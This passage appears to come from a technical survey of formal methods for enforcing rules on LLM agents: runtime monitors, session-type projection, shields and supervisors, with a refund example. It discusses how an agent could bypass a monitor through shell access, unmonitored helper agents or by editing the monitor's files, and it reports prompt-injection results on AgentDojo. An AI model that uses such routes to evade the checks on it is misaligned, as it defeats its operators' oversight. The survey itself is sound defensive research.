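Sikaroudi tested the approach on the 50 airline tasks of τ-bench. The rule required the customer to say "yes" before the agent changed a booking, and the simulated customers were told to push back the first time the agent asked. The standard agent made unconfirmed changes in 29 of 128 runs with Claude Haiku 5.5 and in 13 of 50 with the older gpt-4.1. The Concordat agent made none, but the experiment guaranteed this result by using the same keyword test to detect violations and to unlock the tools. That test would also accept "yes, but not that one". Task success is more informative, and it did not differ significantly between the two agents. The Concordat agent completed 105 of the 128 runs with Haiku, compared with 112 for the standard agent, and 22 of 50 with gpt-4.1, compared with 20.

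### State explosion

The refund search is quick because the graph is small. The number of states multiplies with each thing that can vary independently. Two refund cases running at once, each at one of eight steps, have 64 possible combinations, and ten cases have more than a billion. This growth is called state explosion. Data can cause it too. If the checker must track a refund amount from 1 to 1,000 euros, each state can become a thousand, and if the values have no limit, a complete search may be impossible.

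A checker can often avoid multiplying the states. The shop's rules apply to each case separately, so searching a single case covers all ten. The checker can also test safety rules one at a time. Ten rules with three states each have 59,049 combined states, which makes 708,588 pairs of node and state in a 12-node graph. Ten separate searches visit at most 360 pairs in total and still find any violation.

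These shortcuts fail when cases or agents affect each other, for example when several refund agents draw on one daily budget. In their survey, Dantas and colleagues found no approach that was at once scalable, sound, complete, faithful to the meaning of the requirements and compatible with useful work.

### Protocols between several parties

When agents exchange messages, each participant usually sees only the messages it sends and receives. A refund, for example, may involve the shop's agent, a manager, a warehouse and the customer's own agent. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) as a standard for connecting agents to tools. According to *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (2026), it specifies what an agent can do rather than how agents should interact. Order matters even within MCP, where each session starts with an initialize message. *MCPGuard* (2026)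 points out that a message can have a valid structure and still be illegal at the point in the session when it is sent.

Informal descriptions can hide assumptions about message order. The Universal Commerce Protocol, a Google-led standard for shopping agents, describes checkout through data formats, prose and examples. In *Strabo*, Christie, Singh and Chopra (2026) rewrote the checkout as a formal protocol and found an unstated assumption that the buyer's side waits for each reply before sending the next request. If an agent changes an order and immediately completes the purchase, the network may deliver the completion first, and the shop may then process the unchanged order.

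A more systematic approach is to write one global protocol and derive each participant's part from it, a step called projection. Multiparty session types apply this approach to computer programs. As Masters and Yoshida (2026) explain in *What is a Good Projection?*, a global type describes the whole exchange, and projection turns it into a local type for each participant. A local type is in effect a state machine of the messages that participant may send and receive. A type checker compares each program with its local type. If every program passes and the projection is correct, no program receives a message it cannot handle, and the programs never all get stuck waiting for one another. Under further conditions on the protocol, every message sent eventually arrives.

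Some global protocols can't be enforced locally. Suppose the coffee machine is already in the warehouse when the agent asks the manager to approve the refund. The protocol specifies that the warehouse puts the machine back on sale if the manager approves, and returns it to the customer if the manager refuses. Projection gives each participant the following part:

| Participant | Local part |
|---|---|
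| Refund agent | Send the request, then receive "approved" or "refused" |
| Manager | Receive the request, then send "approved" or "refused" |
| Warehouse | Restock the machine or return it, with no message that shows which |

The warehouse cannot follow the protocol because nobody tells it what the manager decided. *Formally Verified Liveness with Multiparty Session Types in Rocq* (2026) rules out such protocols with a strict definition of projection, which requires a participant that takes no part in a choice to behave the same way in every branch.

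The designer can repair the protocol by having the agent send the warehouse either "restock" or "return". The strict definition still rejects this version because the warehouse behaves differently in the two branches. Looser definitions accept it because the first message the warehouse receives shows which branch applies. Whether a protocol is projectable can therefore depend on the algorithm. The choice of algorithm also affects whether the safety guarantee holds. Masters and Yoshida prove that eight published projections are correct and four are not, so programs can pass the type check under those four and still lack the promised safety.

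### Projection for language-model agents

*Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (Bollig, Függer and Nowak, 2026) applies projection to groups of language-model agents. A message sequence chart has a vertical line for each participant and an arrow for each message. In the paper's system, ZipperGen, each choice and loop has an owner who decides it, and projection automatically adds messages that tell the other participants involved what the owner decided. The warehouse would therefore learn of the manager's decision even if the designer forgot to include a message telling it.

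Some protocols cannot work without such extra messages. In Bollig and colleagues' example, one participant tosses a coin until it comes up tails, and another must take one step for every heads. Only the first participant sees the coin, so the second cannot know when to stop unless the first sends a signal each round.

Every well-formed protocol in ZipperGen's language can be projected into a local program for each participant, without searching the combined states of all the agents. The total size of these programs is at most proportional to the length of the protocol times the number of participants. Bollig and colleagues proved, and checked in the proof assistant Lean, that any partial run can continue to a proper end. The result does not depend on which language model the developer uses, because the local programs are ordinary code that calls a model only for individual actions. It assumes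 that every loop ends and every model call returns.

A protocol can be free of deadlocks and still permit the wrong order. In one of the paper's examples, a planner sends a plan to a human reviewer and to an executor. The executor can finish before the reviewer has read anything, because the review affects only the final report. Such a review would be useless as a control on refunds. To require approval first, a designer must specify that order in the global protocol, and projection then preserves it.

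ZipperGen can also let a language model write the protocol at run time. Bollig and colleagues asked six models, all from 2025 or earlier, to divide an arithmetic problem among three calculators, with a special convention for division by zero. The system rejected any protocol that failed its static checks and let the model try again, up to eight times. GPT-4.1 produced a valid protocol on the first attempt in all 10 runs. All 10 protocols were guaranteed not to deadlock, but only 6 gave the right answer. The other 4 applied the division-by-zero convention to part of the expression instead of the whole. Three smaller models never produced a valid protocol.

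Session types require programs that a type checker can inspect. A language model that freely chooses its actions in a loop has no such code, so another program must enforce its part of the protocol at run time, as Concordat does for a single agent. A shop can do this with its own agent but not with a customer's. In *Pact*, Gopinathan, Feser and colleagues (2026) argue that ordinary projection assumes cooperation and gives a self-interested agent no reason to follow the protocol.

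A basic protocol for selling a book has the seller compute the price from a fixed function, although a real seller would charge whatever the buyer might accept. The language Pact marks such decisions as free choices and records what each side values, so a program can analyse the protocol as a game. In an early test, a naive simulated buyer treated a high price as a sign of quality, and the simulated seller responded by charging high prices for every book. When the buyer reasoned further ahead, it became less confident that price signalled quality. The work is preliminary, and the translation of protocols into games has not yet been proved correct.

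### Guardrails for agents with goals

Agents within one organisation can have conflicting goals too. De Giacomo, Kampik and colleagues (2026) study this in a travel expense process in *Formal Foundations of Agentic Business Process Management*. A traveller files a claim as either customer-facing or internal. An expense handler assesses the documents for customer-facing claims, and a manager decides on internal ones. The traveller's goal is to get the claim approved.

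A strategy specifies a participant's next action after every possible history of the process. De Giacomo and colleagues distinguish three settings:

- Central control: one controller chooses everyone's strategy so that all the goals are met. In the example, it can send well-documented claims to the handler and the rest to the manager, whom it instructs to approve them.
- Separate decisions with explicit assumptions: each participant chooses a strategy based on stated beliefs about the others. If the traveller believes that the manager denies every internal claim, only the customer-facing route can guarantee approval.
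- Separate decisions with implicit assumptions: each participant assumes only that the others do their best to reach their own goals. The traveller then files well-documented claims as customer-facing but poorly documented ones as internal, because the handler has no reason to keep a weak claim alive.

In this framework, a guardrail is the set of strategies that a participant may use, which are those that guarantee its goal within the process. If no strategy guarantees the goal, the guardrail contains the best-effort strategies instead. A strategy is best-effort if no other strategy succeeds in all the same circumstances and in at least one more. A participant breaks the guardrail when no permitted strategy could have produced its behaviour so far, and the monitor can identify the move that caused the breach.

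A guardrail derived this way can be stricter than the process itself. If the manager is assumed to deny everything, a traveller who files an internal claim breaks the guardrail immediately, even though the process permits that choice. The example also shows a danger in deriving guardrails from an agent's own goals. The model does not record whether a trip was really customer-facing, so the guardrail would flag a traveller who honestly files an internal expense and accept one who mislabels it.

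Computing these guardrails is much harder than searching a workflow graph. The program must find strategies that succeed whatever the environment does, and in the worst case the time this takes grows doubly exponentially with the size of the process description and the goals. For example, 2 to the power 2ⁿ is 256 when n = 3 and more than four billion when n = 5.

De Giacomo and colleagues prove that finding a strategy is 2EXPTIME-complete in all three settings, so no method can avoid doubly exponential growth in running time in every case. Checking an additional rule against all the permitted strategies has the same complexity in the size of the process and the goals. In the size of the rule itself, the check is PSPACE-complete, which means it can be done with a moderate amount of memory but probably not always quickly. Once a program has built the monitor for a guardrail, checking a history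 takes time proportional to the history's length.

These are worst-case results, and De Giacomo and colleagues note that tools for a related LTLf problem with the same theoretical complexity perform well in practice, but they have not implemented their own framework. The framework assumes that every participant sees the entire history, whereas the warehouse in the refund example sees only its own messages.

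## Monitors that allow or block each tool call

If an agent may call any tool at any turn, a model checker has nothing useful to search, so a program called a monitor has to check the agent's rules while the agent works. The monitor reads each event of a case as it occurs, then reports the status of every rule.

### Four verdicts on an unfinished case

A closed case either satisfies a rule or violates it. While the case is open, later events can still change the answer, so a monitor distinguishes four verdicts. *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (2020) describes them for business processes with rules in LTLf:

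- Satisfied for good: the rule holds, and no later event can break it.
- Satisfied for now: the rule holds, but a later event could break it.
- Violated for now: the rule would be broken if the case ended here, but a later event could repair it.
- Violated for good: no later event can repair the violation.

The coffee-machine refund, with its accidental retry, produces all four. The table leaves out get_order, check_eligibility and request_approval, which change no verdict here.

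| Latest event | Identification before order access | One approval per refund | Notification after every refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| (case opens) | satisfied for now | satisfied for now | satisfied for now |
| identify_customer (match) | satisfied for good | satisfied for now | satisfied for now |
| approved | satisfied for good | satisfied for now | satisfied for now |
| issue_refund | satisfied for good | satisfied for now | violated for now |
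| issue_refund (retry) | satisfied for good | violated for good | violated for now |

If the agent had called notify instead of retrying, the notification rule would have returned to "satisfied for now". The rule cannot be permanently satisfied while the case is open, because another refund might follow.

A program can work out these verdicts in advance by labelling the states of each rule's automaton. The notification rule has two states, "nothing owed" and "notification owed". A case may end only when nothing is owed, but it can always move between the two states, so both verdicts are temporary. The approval rule has a "violated" state that no event leads out of, so that verdict is permanent. The monitor then needs only one look-up per rule for each event.

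*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents a monitoring framework called ContrAgent. Instead of building the whole automaton, ContrAgent stores the part of each formula that the rest of the trace still has to satisfy, and updates it at every event. The computation per event does not grow with the length of the trace. However, ContrAgent reports a permanent violation only when the remaining formula simplifies to "false", which may happen some events after the violation became unavoidable.

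### From a verdict to a refusal

Enforcement goes beyond monitoring by acting on the verdict, for example by blocking the call or passing it to a person. For live events, Xavier and colleagues map each violation to one of four responses: warn, block, halt or escalate. If the shop chose "warn" for its approval rule, the monitor would log the violation but let the second refund go out.

To judge a call before it runs, ContrAgent provisionally adds it to the trace, reads the verdicts, and removes the call if it is refused. If a refused refund stayed in the trace, the monitor would wait for a notification about a refund that was never paid.

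An enforcing program should refuse a call only when the verdict is "violated for good". Every proper refund changes the notification rule's verdict to "violated for now", so a program that also refused calls on that verdict would block all refunds.

Results are harder to control than calls because a result arrives after the tool has run. ContrAgent can withhold a result that breaks a rule from the model, but this does not undo what the tool did.

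### What a monitor can enforce by halting

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) studies monitors that watch a program's steps and terminate the program when it is about to break a rule. It proves that such monitors can enforce only safety properties.

The proof relies on the fact that a monitor can observe only the steps taken so far. Since the program may also stop at any moment, the monitor must prevent any trace that would be unacceptable as a final result, even if a later step might have repaired it. It must also reject every bad run after finitely many steps. A rule that meets both conditions is a safety property.

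A halting monitor can enforce the notification rule only by preventing the refund itself, because a case that stops right after the refund breaks the rule. Forbidding all refunds enforces the rule in the sense that no customer receives money without a notice. Schneider points out that enforcing a stricter rule always enforces a looser one too, but may forbid acceptable behaviour.

His own example comes from electronic commerce. Once a customer has paid, a monitor can stop the seller from doing anything except delivering the service, but it cannot ensure delivery because the seller may do nothing.

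Schneider's monitors are security automata, which have states and transitions like the refund table. They need no accepting states because they accept any run in which every step has a transition. For the approval rule, issue_refund has a transition from "approval ready" but not from "no approval". If the program attempts a step that has no transition from the current state, the monitor terminates the program.

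Terminating a whole agent over one bad call is drastic, and most agent systems instead refuse the call and tell the model why. Schneider also considered this variant and concluded that letting monitors notify the program instead of halting it would not enlarge the set of enforceable rules.

Monitors also cannot enforce some safety properties. Suppose the shop promises to notify customers within 24 hours of a refund. This is a safety property because a violation becomes visible after a finite time and cannot be reversed. But the violation happens when the last hour passes, and no monitor can block the passing of time. It is an uncontrollable event, as are an employee's decision and a tool's result. If the rule counted the agent's steps instead of hours, the monitor could halt the agent before it exceeded the limit.

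### Holding actions back and adding new ones

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker extended Schneider's theory with edit automata, which can suppress actions and insert others. Riganelli and colleagues (2017), in *Verifying Policy Enforcers*, define an edit automaton by a transition function:

`δ: Q × Σ → Q × Σ*`

Q is the set of states, Σ the set of actions, and Σ* the set of finite sequences of actions, including the empty one. The function takes the current state and a proposed action, and returns the next state and the actions to carry out. A monitor that only blocks can return either the proposed action or no action, while an edit automaton can return any finite sequence of actions.

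This makes it possible to enforce the notification rule by holding each refund back:

| Current state | Proposed action | Next state | Actions carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing held | issue_refund | Refund held | none |
| Refund held | notify | Nothing held | issue_refund, notify |

If the agent stalls after requesting the refund, no money has left and the rule still holds. According to *On Runtime Enforcement via Suppressions* (2018), edit automata can enforce some liveness properties as well as safety properties. Ligatti and his colleagues call an enforcer sound if everything it lets out obeys the rule, and transparent if it doesn't change runs that already obey it. The automaton in the table meets both standards, since a refund followed by a notification comes out in the same order.

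The theory treats actions as outputs that an enforcer can delay. An agent's tool call is also a question, because the model chooses its next step after reading the result. If the application holds the refund back, it must decide what to tell the model:

- If it returns nothing, the loop stops. The model never gets the turn in which it would have called notify.
- If it invents a success message, the agent may tell the customer that the money is on its way, and the payment may then fail because the card has expired.
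- If it reports truthfully that the refund is waiting, the agent can continue only if notify needs no data from the refund, such as a payment reference. The agent may also wait for the refund to finish, or request it again.

Holding back an action works better when the agent does not need its result. For instance, an application can collect outgoing emails and send them when the case closes.

Insertion often suits agents better. Ordinary code can send the notification after each successful refund, since the order number and the amount are already in the record. The code then has to tell the model that the notification was sent, or the customer may receive two. But code cannot insert an approval, because an approval counts only if an employee gave it.

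Enforcers that edit actions can also interfere with one another. One enforcer might insert a notification after each refund while another suppresses messages to customers who have opted out. Whether the notice goes out depends on which enforcer acts last. Halting monitors, by contrast, combine easily. If one enforces the identification rule and another the approval rule, together they enforce both. *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* (2021) reports that enforcers can be combined this way for safety properties but not for all regular properties, the rules a finite state machine can describe. It also notes that an edit automaton with finitely many states can enforce only some regular properties.

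### Refusing to close the case

The shop can enforce part of the notification rule without editing anything, because its application controls when a case closes. The shop adds a close_case event and a rule that forbids it while a notification is owed. Closing too early is immediately visible and cannot be undone, so the new rule is a safety property, which a monitor can enforce by refusing close_case.

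At the end of a session, ContrAgent similarly sends the agent a message for each outstanding duty, requesting the missing action. If the agent does not perform it, the final verdict is a failure. A designer can also write a stricter rule that requires notify to be the very next call after a refund. ContrAgent then prompts the agent to call notify and rejects any other call.

This guarantees only that no case closes without a notification. A monitor cannot make a model take an action, so the case stays open if the agent crashes, uses up its budget, or keeps answering that the work is done.

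Xiao and colleagues saw a milder form of this in tests on SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks with explicit procedures. In the healthcare tasks that the procedures permitted, their monitor lowered the success rate from 90% to 83%. The agent received a message explaining why the monitor had refused its call and could have tried again, but did not. A shop therefore needs ordinary code as a fallback, such as code that sends the notice after three refused attempts to close, or that assigns the case to an employee.

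### AgentSpec: triggers, conditions and responses

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, offer a small rule language for developers. Each rule has a trigger, conditions to check and one or more responses. The shop's approval rule could look like this:

```
rule @large_refund
trigger
    issue_refund
check
    amount_above_200
    !has_unused_approval
enforce
    user_inspection
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". When the agent is about to issue a refund, AgentSpec evaluates the conditions, and if all of them are true it applies the response. There are four responses:

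- stop ends the run.
- user_inspection asks a person whether to proceed.
- invoke_action carries out a prepared action.
- llm_self_examine tells the model which rule its plan broke and lets it choose a corrective action.

In the theory's terms, `stop` is Schneider's halt and `invoke_action` is an insertion. Self-examination gives the weakest assurance because it returns the decision to the model.

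AgentSpec connects to LangChain, a framework for building agents, at three points: before an action, after its result, and when the agent finishes. A rule that runs when the agent finishes could look for refunds without a notification and send the missing notices. The language has no operators for the order of steps, so the developer must write the condition has_unused_approval as a Python function that goes through the earlier steps and matches approvals to refunds. A counting error in that function would not be visible in the rule.

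Wang and colleagues tested the rules on agents that write code, control a household robot or drive a car. They gave the coding agent 25 categories of risky instructions, with 30 cases each. The agent tried to run code 422 times, and the rules flagged 333 of these attempts (79%). The paper reports over 90%, which is consistent with these counts if one excludes two categories in which the agent's code did not contain the intended bug. The researchers then inspected the flagged programs and let 58 through as harmless, so about one in six alarms was false.

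The household agent completed no hazardous tasks with the rules in place. Without them, it had completed 79% of the tasks in the worst category, which involved breaking or dropping things. Its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. Checking the conditions took less than three milliseconds on average. The tests favoured the rules, because the researchers had written the rules from detailed descriptions of the risks being tested.

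### Agent-C: asking a solver before each call

Agent-C, the system that Kamath and colleagues built, does have operators for order. A rule of the form "before" names a tool, a condition on that call, a second tool that must have run earlier, and a condition that links the two. For the shop's approval rule, it could read:

`before(issue_refund(order=o, amount=a), a > 200, r:request_approval(order=p), output(r) == "approved" && o == p)`

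In words, before any refund above 200 euros, a request for approval of the same order must have returned "approved". This rule alone would let the coffee-machine retry through, because the earlier approval still lies in the past when the second refund arrives. The shop could add a rule that forbids a certain sequence:

`~seq(issue_refund(order=o), True, issue_refund(order=p), o == p)`

It forbids two refunds for the same order. An "after" rule covers the notification. Conditions can also query the company's systems through read-only functions, for example to compare the proposed payment method with the one used to pay for the order.

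When the model proposes a call, Agent-C translates the question of whether to allow it into logic:

1. Each rule becomes a statement about positions in the trace. The approval rule says that for every position with a refund above 200 euros, there is an earlier position with a granted request for the same order.
2. The events so far become facts about the positions they occupy.
3. The proposed call becomes a fact about the next position. All later positions remain open.
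4. Z3, a program that searches for values satisfying logical and arithmetical conditions, looks for a way to fill the open positions so that every statement is true.

If Z3 finds a continuation that satisfies the rules, the call may run. If none exists, the call would leave a rule permanently violated. At the coffee-machine retry, the trace would already contain two refunds for one order, so no continuation could satisfy the rule. The algorithm releases a call only when Z3 finds a solution, so a query still undecided after the two-minute limit should also block the call.

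When Agent-C rejects a tool call, it has the model try again. If the model's weights are public, Agent-C controls text generation directly, so it can discard the rejected call, return to the point where the model was choosing the tool's name, and sample again with a penalty on the rejected choice. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not expose the necessary probabilities, so Agent-C prompts their models again for a whole new call. After a set number of failures, it adds an error message to the conversation, and the model can try something else on its next turn.

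Direct control is more efficient than prompting again. On ordinary retail tasks with the small model Qwen3-8B, it discarded about 18 tokens per run, compared with 257 for prompting again. The agent also completed 42.1% of tasks within the rules, up from 36.5%.

Kamath and colleagues prove that a compliant trace stays compliant after any tool call Agent-C releases. The proof follows the code, in which the only branch that returns a real tool call comes after Z3 has found a solution. Their guarantee that required actions get done is weaker. If the model stops before sending a required notification, Agent-C ends the run and marks it as an error. The theorem about complete runs covers only runs that end without this mark.

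### What Agent-C's perfect score measures

In tests on τ-bench, Agent-C raised GPT-5's average conformance, the share of tasks with no rule broken, from 83.7% to 100%. Utility, the share of tasks completed with no rule broken, rose from 66.1% to 70.6%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, conformance rose from 77.4% to 100% and utility from 71.8% to 75.2%.

The conformance averages include the 17 adversarial retail tasks and 17 similar airline tasks. How the utility averages were calculated is less clear. GPT-5's utility rose from 71.0% to 73.6% on the 115 ordinary retail tasks and from 38.0% to 42.8% on the 50 airline tasks. Weighted by the number of tasks, the average rose from 61.0% to 64.3%, which is less than the headline gain.

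Agent-C blocks every call that breaks its rules, so its perfect conformance score would be stronger evidence that it follows the written policy if the scoring had used a separate set of rules. Kamath and colleagues measured conformance from the finished traces and describe no separate rules for scoring them. If they used the enforced rules, a score below 100% would have revealed a bug in the program, but the perfect score does not show that the formal rules capture the written policy.

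Their measure of harm is more independent. For each adversarial task, the researchers listed by hand the sequence of calls that would count as malicious. Without Agent-C, GPT-5 completed such a sequence in 3.9% of the retail tasks and 2.0% of the airline tasks, compared with none when Agent-C was used.

Utility also depends on an outside test, τ-bench, which decides whether the task succeeded, but a task counts only if the agent also broke no rule. An unrestricted agent that skips a required step gets no credit even if it reaches the right result, while Agent-C may make the same agent take the step and so get the credit. Part of the gain in utility may come from such cases, so the gain does not show that Agent-C helps an agent finish tasks it would otherwise have failed.

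SOPBench uses its own labels, independent of ContrAgent's rules, to determine which tasks an agent should refuse. Under those rules, an agent with Gemini 2.5 Flash handled 98% of these tasks correctly, but only 83% of the university ones. Xiao and colleagues attribute the gap to a permitted change that the benchmark's scoring could not distinguish from the forbidden one.

### Five premises for a guarantee

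A proof like Agent-C's concerns the trace and the formal rules. To conclude that the shop will never pay a large refund without approval, one needs five premises:

1. Every action that could break the rule passes through the monitor.
2. The rule is enforceable, meaning that the monitor can prevent every violation by refusing events under its control.
3. The formal language can express the rule.
4. The recorded events match what really happened, so that "approved" appears only when an employee has approved.
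5. The formal rule is the one the shop needs, with no missing cases.

The conclusion follows whatever the model does, as long as all five conditions hold. If one fails, an unapproved refund may go out even though the monitor works as its designers proved.

### Can an action bypass the monitor?

Schneider's slides, *Science of Security Historical Perspective*, trace the requirement that no action bypass the monitor to the reference monitor that Anderson described in 1972. A reference monitor gains control at every event the policy covers, and nobody can tamper with it. Schneider adds that a rule against sending messages works only if its author has found all the "many ways to send messages", including obscure ones.

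The refund agent has few obvious ways to pay out money, but a larger agent may have several. If it can run shell commands and read the payment system's password, it can send the payment request directly, and the monitor will receive a shell command instead of a call to issue_refund. A helper agent with its own tools may have no monitor. The safest arrangement is for the payment system to accept refunds only from the monitored gateway, and for only the gateway to hold the password, so that a request sent any other way fails even if nobody thought to block it.

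Code execution is a subtler problem because one tool call can contain many actions. When a call runs a Python program, AgentSpec checks the program's text for patterns, such as a command that deletes files. But a program can delete a file in many ways, and some may not match the pattern. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that following the flow of data through a program would make one of their checks more accurate, and they describe the current version as an initial safeguard.

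A monitor that observes every call in one case can also miss a violation that spans two cases. Suppose the customer asks for the same refund by chat and by email, and a different agent handles each request. Each trace contains one approval and one refund, so both satisfy the rules. To catch the duplicate, the monitor must store refunds by order in a record that both agents share. It must also check and update that record in a single step, or both refunds may pass before either is recorded. Agent-C assumes that no other process changes the company's data while it works, which would not be true here.

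Some harm involves no tool call. Xiao and colleagues replayed recorded runs of 22 models on AgentDojo, a test that hides an attacker's instructions in emails, calendar entries and search results. Rules written without knowledge of the attacks reduced the share that succeeded from 18.0% to 5.3%. In 82% of the attacks that still succeeded, the agent made no malicious tool call. Some only distracted the agent from its task, and others changed its reply. A refund agent could also promise a customer 340 euros in the chat without calling issue_refund. To control such promises, the shop would have to treat each outgoing message as an event and check its content.

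The agent must also be unable to change the monitor. Schneider requires that the monitored program cannot write to the automaton's states or transitions. If a coding agent can edit files on its own machine, the rules, the record of past events and the checking program must be kept somewhere the agent cannot write.

### Can the monitor prevent every violation?

Whether a rule is enforceable depends on which events the monitor can refuse. The shop's rules, with two deadlines added, come out as follows:

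| Rule | What a monitor can do |
|---|---|
| Identification before order access | Refuse get_order |
| One approval for each refund above 200 euros | Refuse issue_refund |
| A notification after every refund | Refuse to close the case |
| A notification within 24 hours | Report the delay |
| An employee's decision within two days | Report the delay |

When a rule depends on something outside the agent, a monitor can at least identify whether the agent was at fault. ContrAgent divides each rule into an assumption about the agent's surroundings and a guarantee that the agent must keep if the assumption holds. The shop might assume that the approval system supplies a valid spending limit, and require the agent to stay within it. If the system supplies no limit, ContrAgent reports a failed assumption rather than a violation by the agent.

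An agent may get stuck even when the monitor can fully enforce a rule. Dantas and colleagues consider runtime monitoring the most mature way to enforce rules on agents, but find that its guarantees cover only single steps or short stretches of work. Agent-C, for example, allows a call if some series of later steps could still satisfy the rules, but those steps may depend on an approval that an employee never gives.

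## Shields and supervisors that look ahead

Agent-C checks whether some continuation could still satisfy the rules. This is not enough when the rest of the case depends on an event the agent cannot control, such as a payment provider's response. A shield accounts for such events. Before the agent starts work, a program calculates the states from which a violation could become unavoidable, and the shield then refuses every call that leads into one of them.

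### Cancelling an order too early

Suppose the customer changes her mind about the 340-euro coffee machine before it ships. The agent must return her money and use the shop's new cancel_order tool to cancel the order. An employee has approved the refund, and the agent has requested it from the payment provider, which will answer "paid" or "declined". Under a new shop rule, no case may combine a cancelled order with a declined refund, because the customer would have neither the coffee machine nor the money.

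While the answer is pending, the agent calls cancel_order. The call breaks no rule, since the provider hasn't declined the refund, so a monitor that checks only this step lets it run. Then the provider declines the refund because the customer's card has expired. The monitor reports a violation, but the last event it could have refused was the cancellation, because it cannot refuse the provider's answer.

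The case has eight possible states:

| State | Order | Refund | Possible next events |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | open | not requested | issue_refund → B, cancel_order → E |
| B | open | pending | paid → C, declined → D, cancel_order → F |
| C | open | paid | cancel_order → G |
| D | open | declined | issue_refund → B, cancel_order → H |
| E | cancelled | not requested | issue_refund → F |
| F | cancelled | pending | paid → G, declined → H |
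| G | cancelled | paid | none |
| H | cancelled | declined | none (forbidden) |

The agent can also wait in any state. A case may properly end in G, or in D, where the customer keeps her order and an employee takes over.

The calculation treats the case as a game between two players. The agent chooses the tool calls, and the environment chooses everything else, always to the agent's disadvantage. The program works backwards from the forbidden state:

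1. The unsafe set starts with H.
2. F joins the set, because the uncontrollable event "declined" leads from F to H.
3. No uncontrollable event leads from any other state into F or H, so the set is complete.

B stays outside the set because the provider's answer leads only to C or D, and the agent can avoid F by not cancelling. If the agent could not wait, the program would also have to add any state where every available call led into the set.

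The shield permits a call only if it leads to one of the six safe states. It therefore blocks cancel_order in B. If the provider then answers "paid", the case moves to C, where the shield permits cancel_order.

### Safe but unable to finish

The agent might instead cancel the order before it requests any refund. The shield permits this because E is a safe state, since the provider cannot decline a refund that nobody has requested. But the shield refuses issue_refund, the only call that leads out of E, because it leads to F. The agent can then obey the rule forever by doing nothing, while the customer has neither her coffee machine nor her money.

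An enforcing program is nonblocking if, from every state that it lets a case reach, some permitted sequence of events leads to a proper end. The shield for the order rule is not nonblocking, because it lets cases into E. To fix this, the program also removes every state from which a case cannot reach a proper end without passing through the unsafe set. An uncontrollable event may lead from a remaining state into a removed one, so the program alternates between the two kinds of removal until nothing changes. In this example it removes only E. It now refuses cancel_order in A as well, so the agent has to request the refund, wait for the answer, and cancel only after the provider has paid.

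Even then, nonblocking means only that a case can finish. If the provider never answers, the case stays in B.

"Nonblocking" also has a weaker meaning in work on shields. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (Corsi, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) calls a controller nonblocking if it never runs out of permitted moves. By that definition, an agent that waits in E forever is not blocked.

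### Shields for agents that learn by trial and error

Roderick Bloem and others proposed the shield in 2015 as a program that corrects another system's output. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted it to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Such an agent ordinarily finds out that an action is harmful by trying it, but a shield prevents the harm both during and after training.

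One of their examples is a water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second, up to 1 litre per second flows out, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The shield refuses to open the valve when the level is above 93 litres. At 94 litres, three seconds of maximum inflow with no outflow would fill the tank, and the valve could not close any sooner. The danger comes from the valve's minimum opening time, just as it comes from the pending answer in the coffee-machine order.

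Alshiekh and colleagues place the shield in one of two positions:

- Before the agent, it masks actions. At each step, it gives the agent a list of the safe ones, and the agent chooses from the list.
- After the agent, it replaces actions. It passes a safe choice on unchanged and substitutes a safe action for an unsafe one. The agent can also submit a ranking, from which the shield takes the first safe action.

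Replacement works even with an agent that has finished training and has no information about the shield. But an agent that trains behind a replacing shield may never learn to avoid unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay after training. Masking resembles Concordat, which shows a language model only the tools that are legal in the current state. Replacement suits language models less well. For example, if a shield replaced cancel_order with a pause without informing the model, the agent might tell the customer that it had cancelled her order.

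The researchers tested shields in two grid worlds, a simulated car, the Atari game Seaquest and the water tank. They report computing times of at most two seconds. The unshielded car was still hitting walls at the end of the simulation, while the shielded one never crashed and learned faster. In Seaquest, where the player's submarine must surface before its oxygen runs out, the shield prevented all violations without changing the score. In the water tank, agents found the best strategy with or without a shield, but much sooner with one.

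How a shield corrects an agent can also affect what the agent learns. In the larger grid world, the only agent to find the best route was one that submitted three ranked actions and was not punished for unsafe choices. Agents that submitted a single action or were punished settled on a worse route.

A shield needs a model of the environment, which Alshiekh and colleagues call the "main downside" of the approach. The model can be coarse, but it must include everything the environment might do. If the environment does something that the model rules out, the calculation counts this as a win for the agent, and the guarantee no longer holds. Suppose the payment provider can reverse a payment after reporting it as paid. The eight-state model has no such event, so the shield permits the cancellation in C, and a later reversal leaves the customer with nothing.

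Within the limits of the model, the shield interferes as little as possible. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that it blocks an action only if some environment consistent with the model could then cause a violation whatever the agent did next. The shield therefore blocks the early cancellation even if the provider declines only one refund in a million.

*Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2020) reports that the work of building a shield in advance grows exponentially with the number of quantities that describe states and actions. It proposes instead analysing only the decisions just ahead, while the agent is still carrying out its previous decision.

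A shield also has to be rebuilt when the rules change. To save time, Corsi and colleagues compute one shield per rule in advance and combine the relevant ones at run time. The combined shield permits only the actions that all of those shields permit. If one shield permits only waiting and another only cancelling, no action remains, so their program removes that state, blocks every action that might lead to it, and repeats the check. In tests with a simulated robot that discovered obstacles as it moved, each update took from a fraction of a second to a few seconds. Computing a new shield from scratch took up to five times as long.

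### Monitors, shields and supervisors

Control engineers developed a closely related method for machines such as production lines. P. J. Ramadge and W. M. Wonham published the theory in 1987. Their supervisor monitors a system's events and can disable only the controllable ones. It cannot force an event to happen. A shield that replaces actions does more, because it selects an action itself. But engineers usually require a supervisor to be nonblocking, while a shield as Alshiekh and colleagues define it only has to prevent violations.

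The two methods developed largely separately, supervisors in control engineering and shields in the branch of computer science that derives programs from logical rules. *Supervisory control and reactive synthesis* (Ehlers, Lafortune and colleagues, 2016) establishes a formal connection between the two fields.

For the coffee-machine order, the three kinds of program treat a call to cancel_order as follows:

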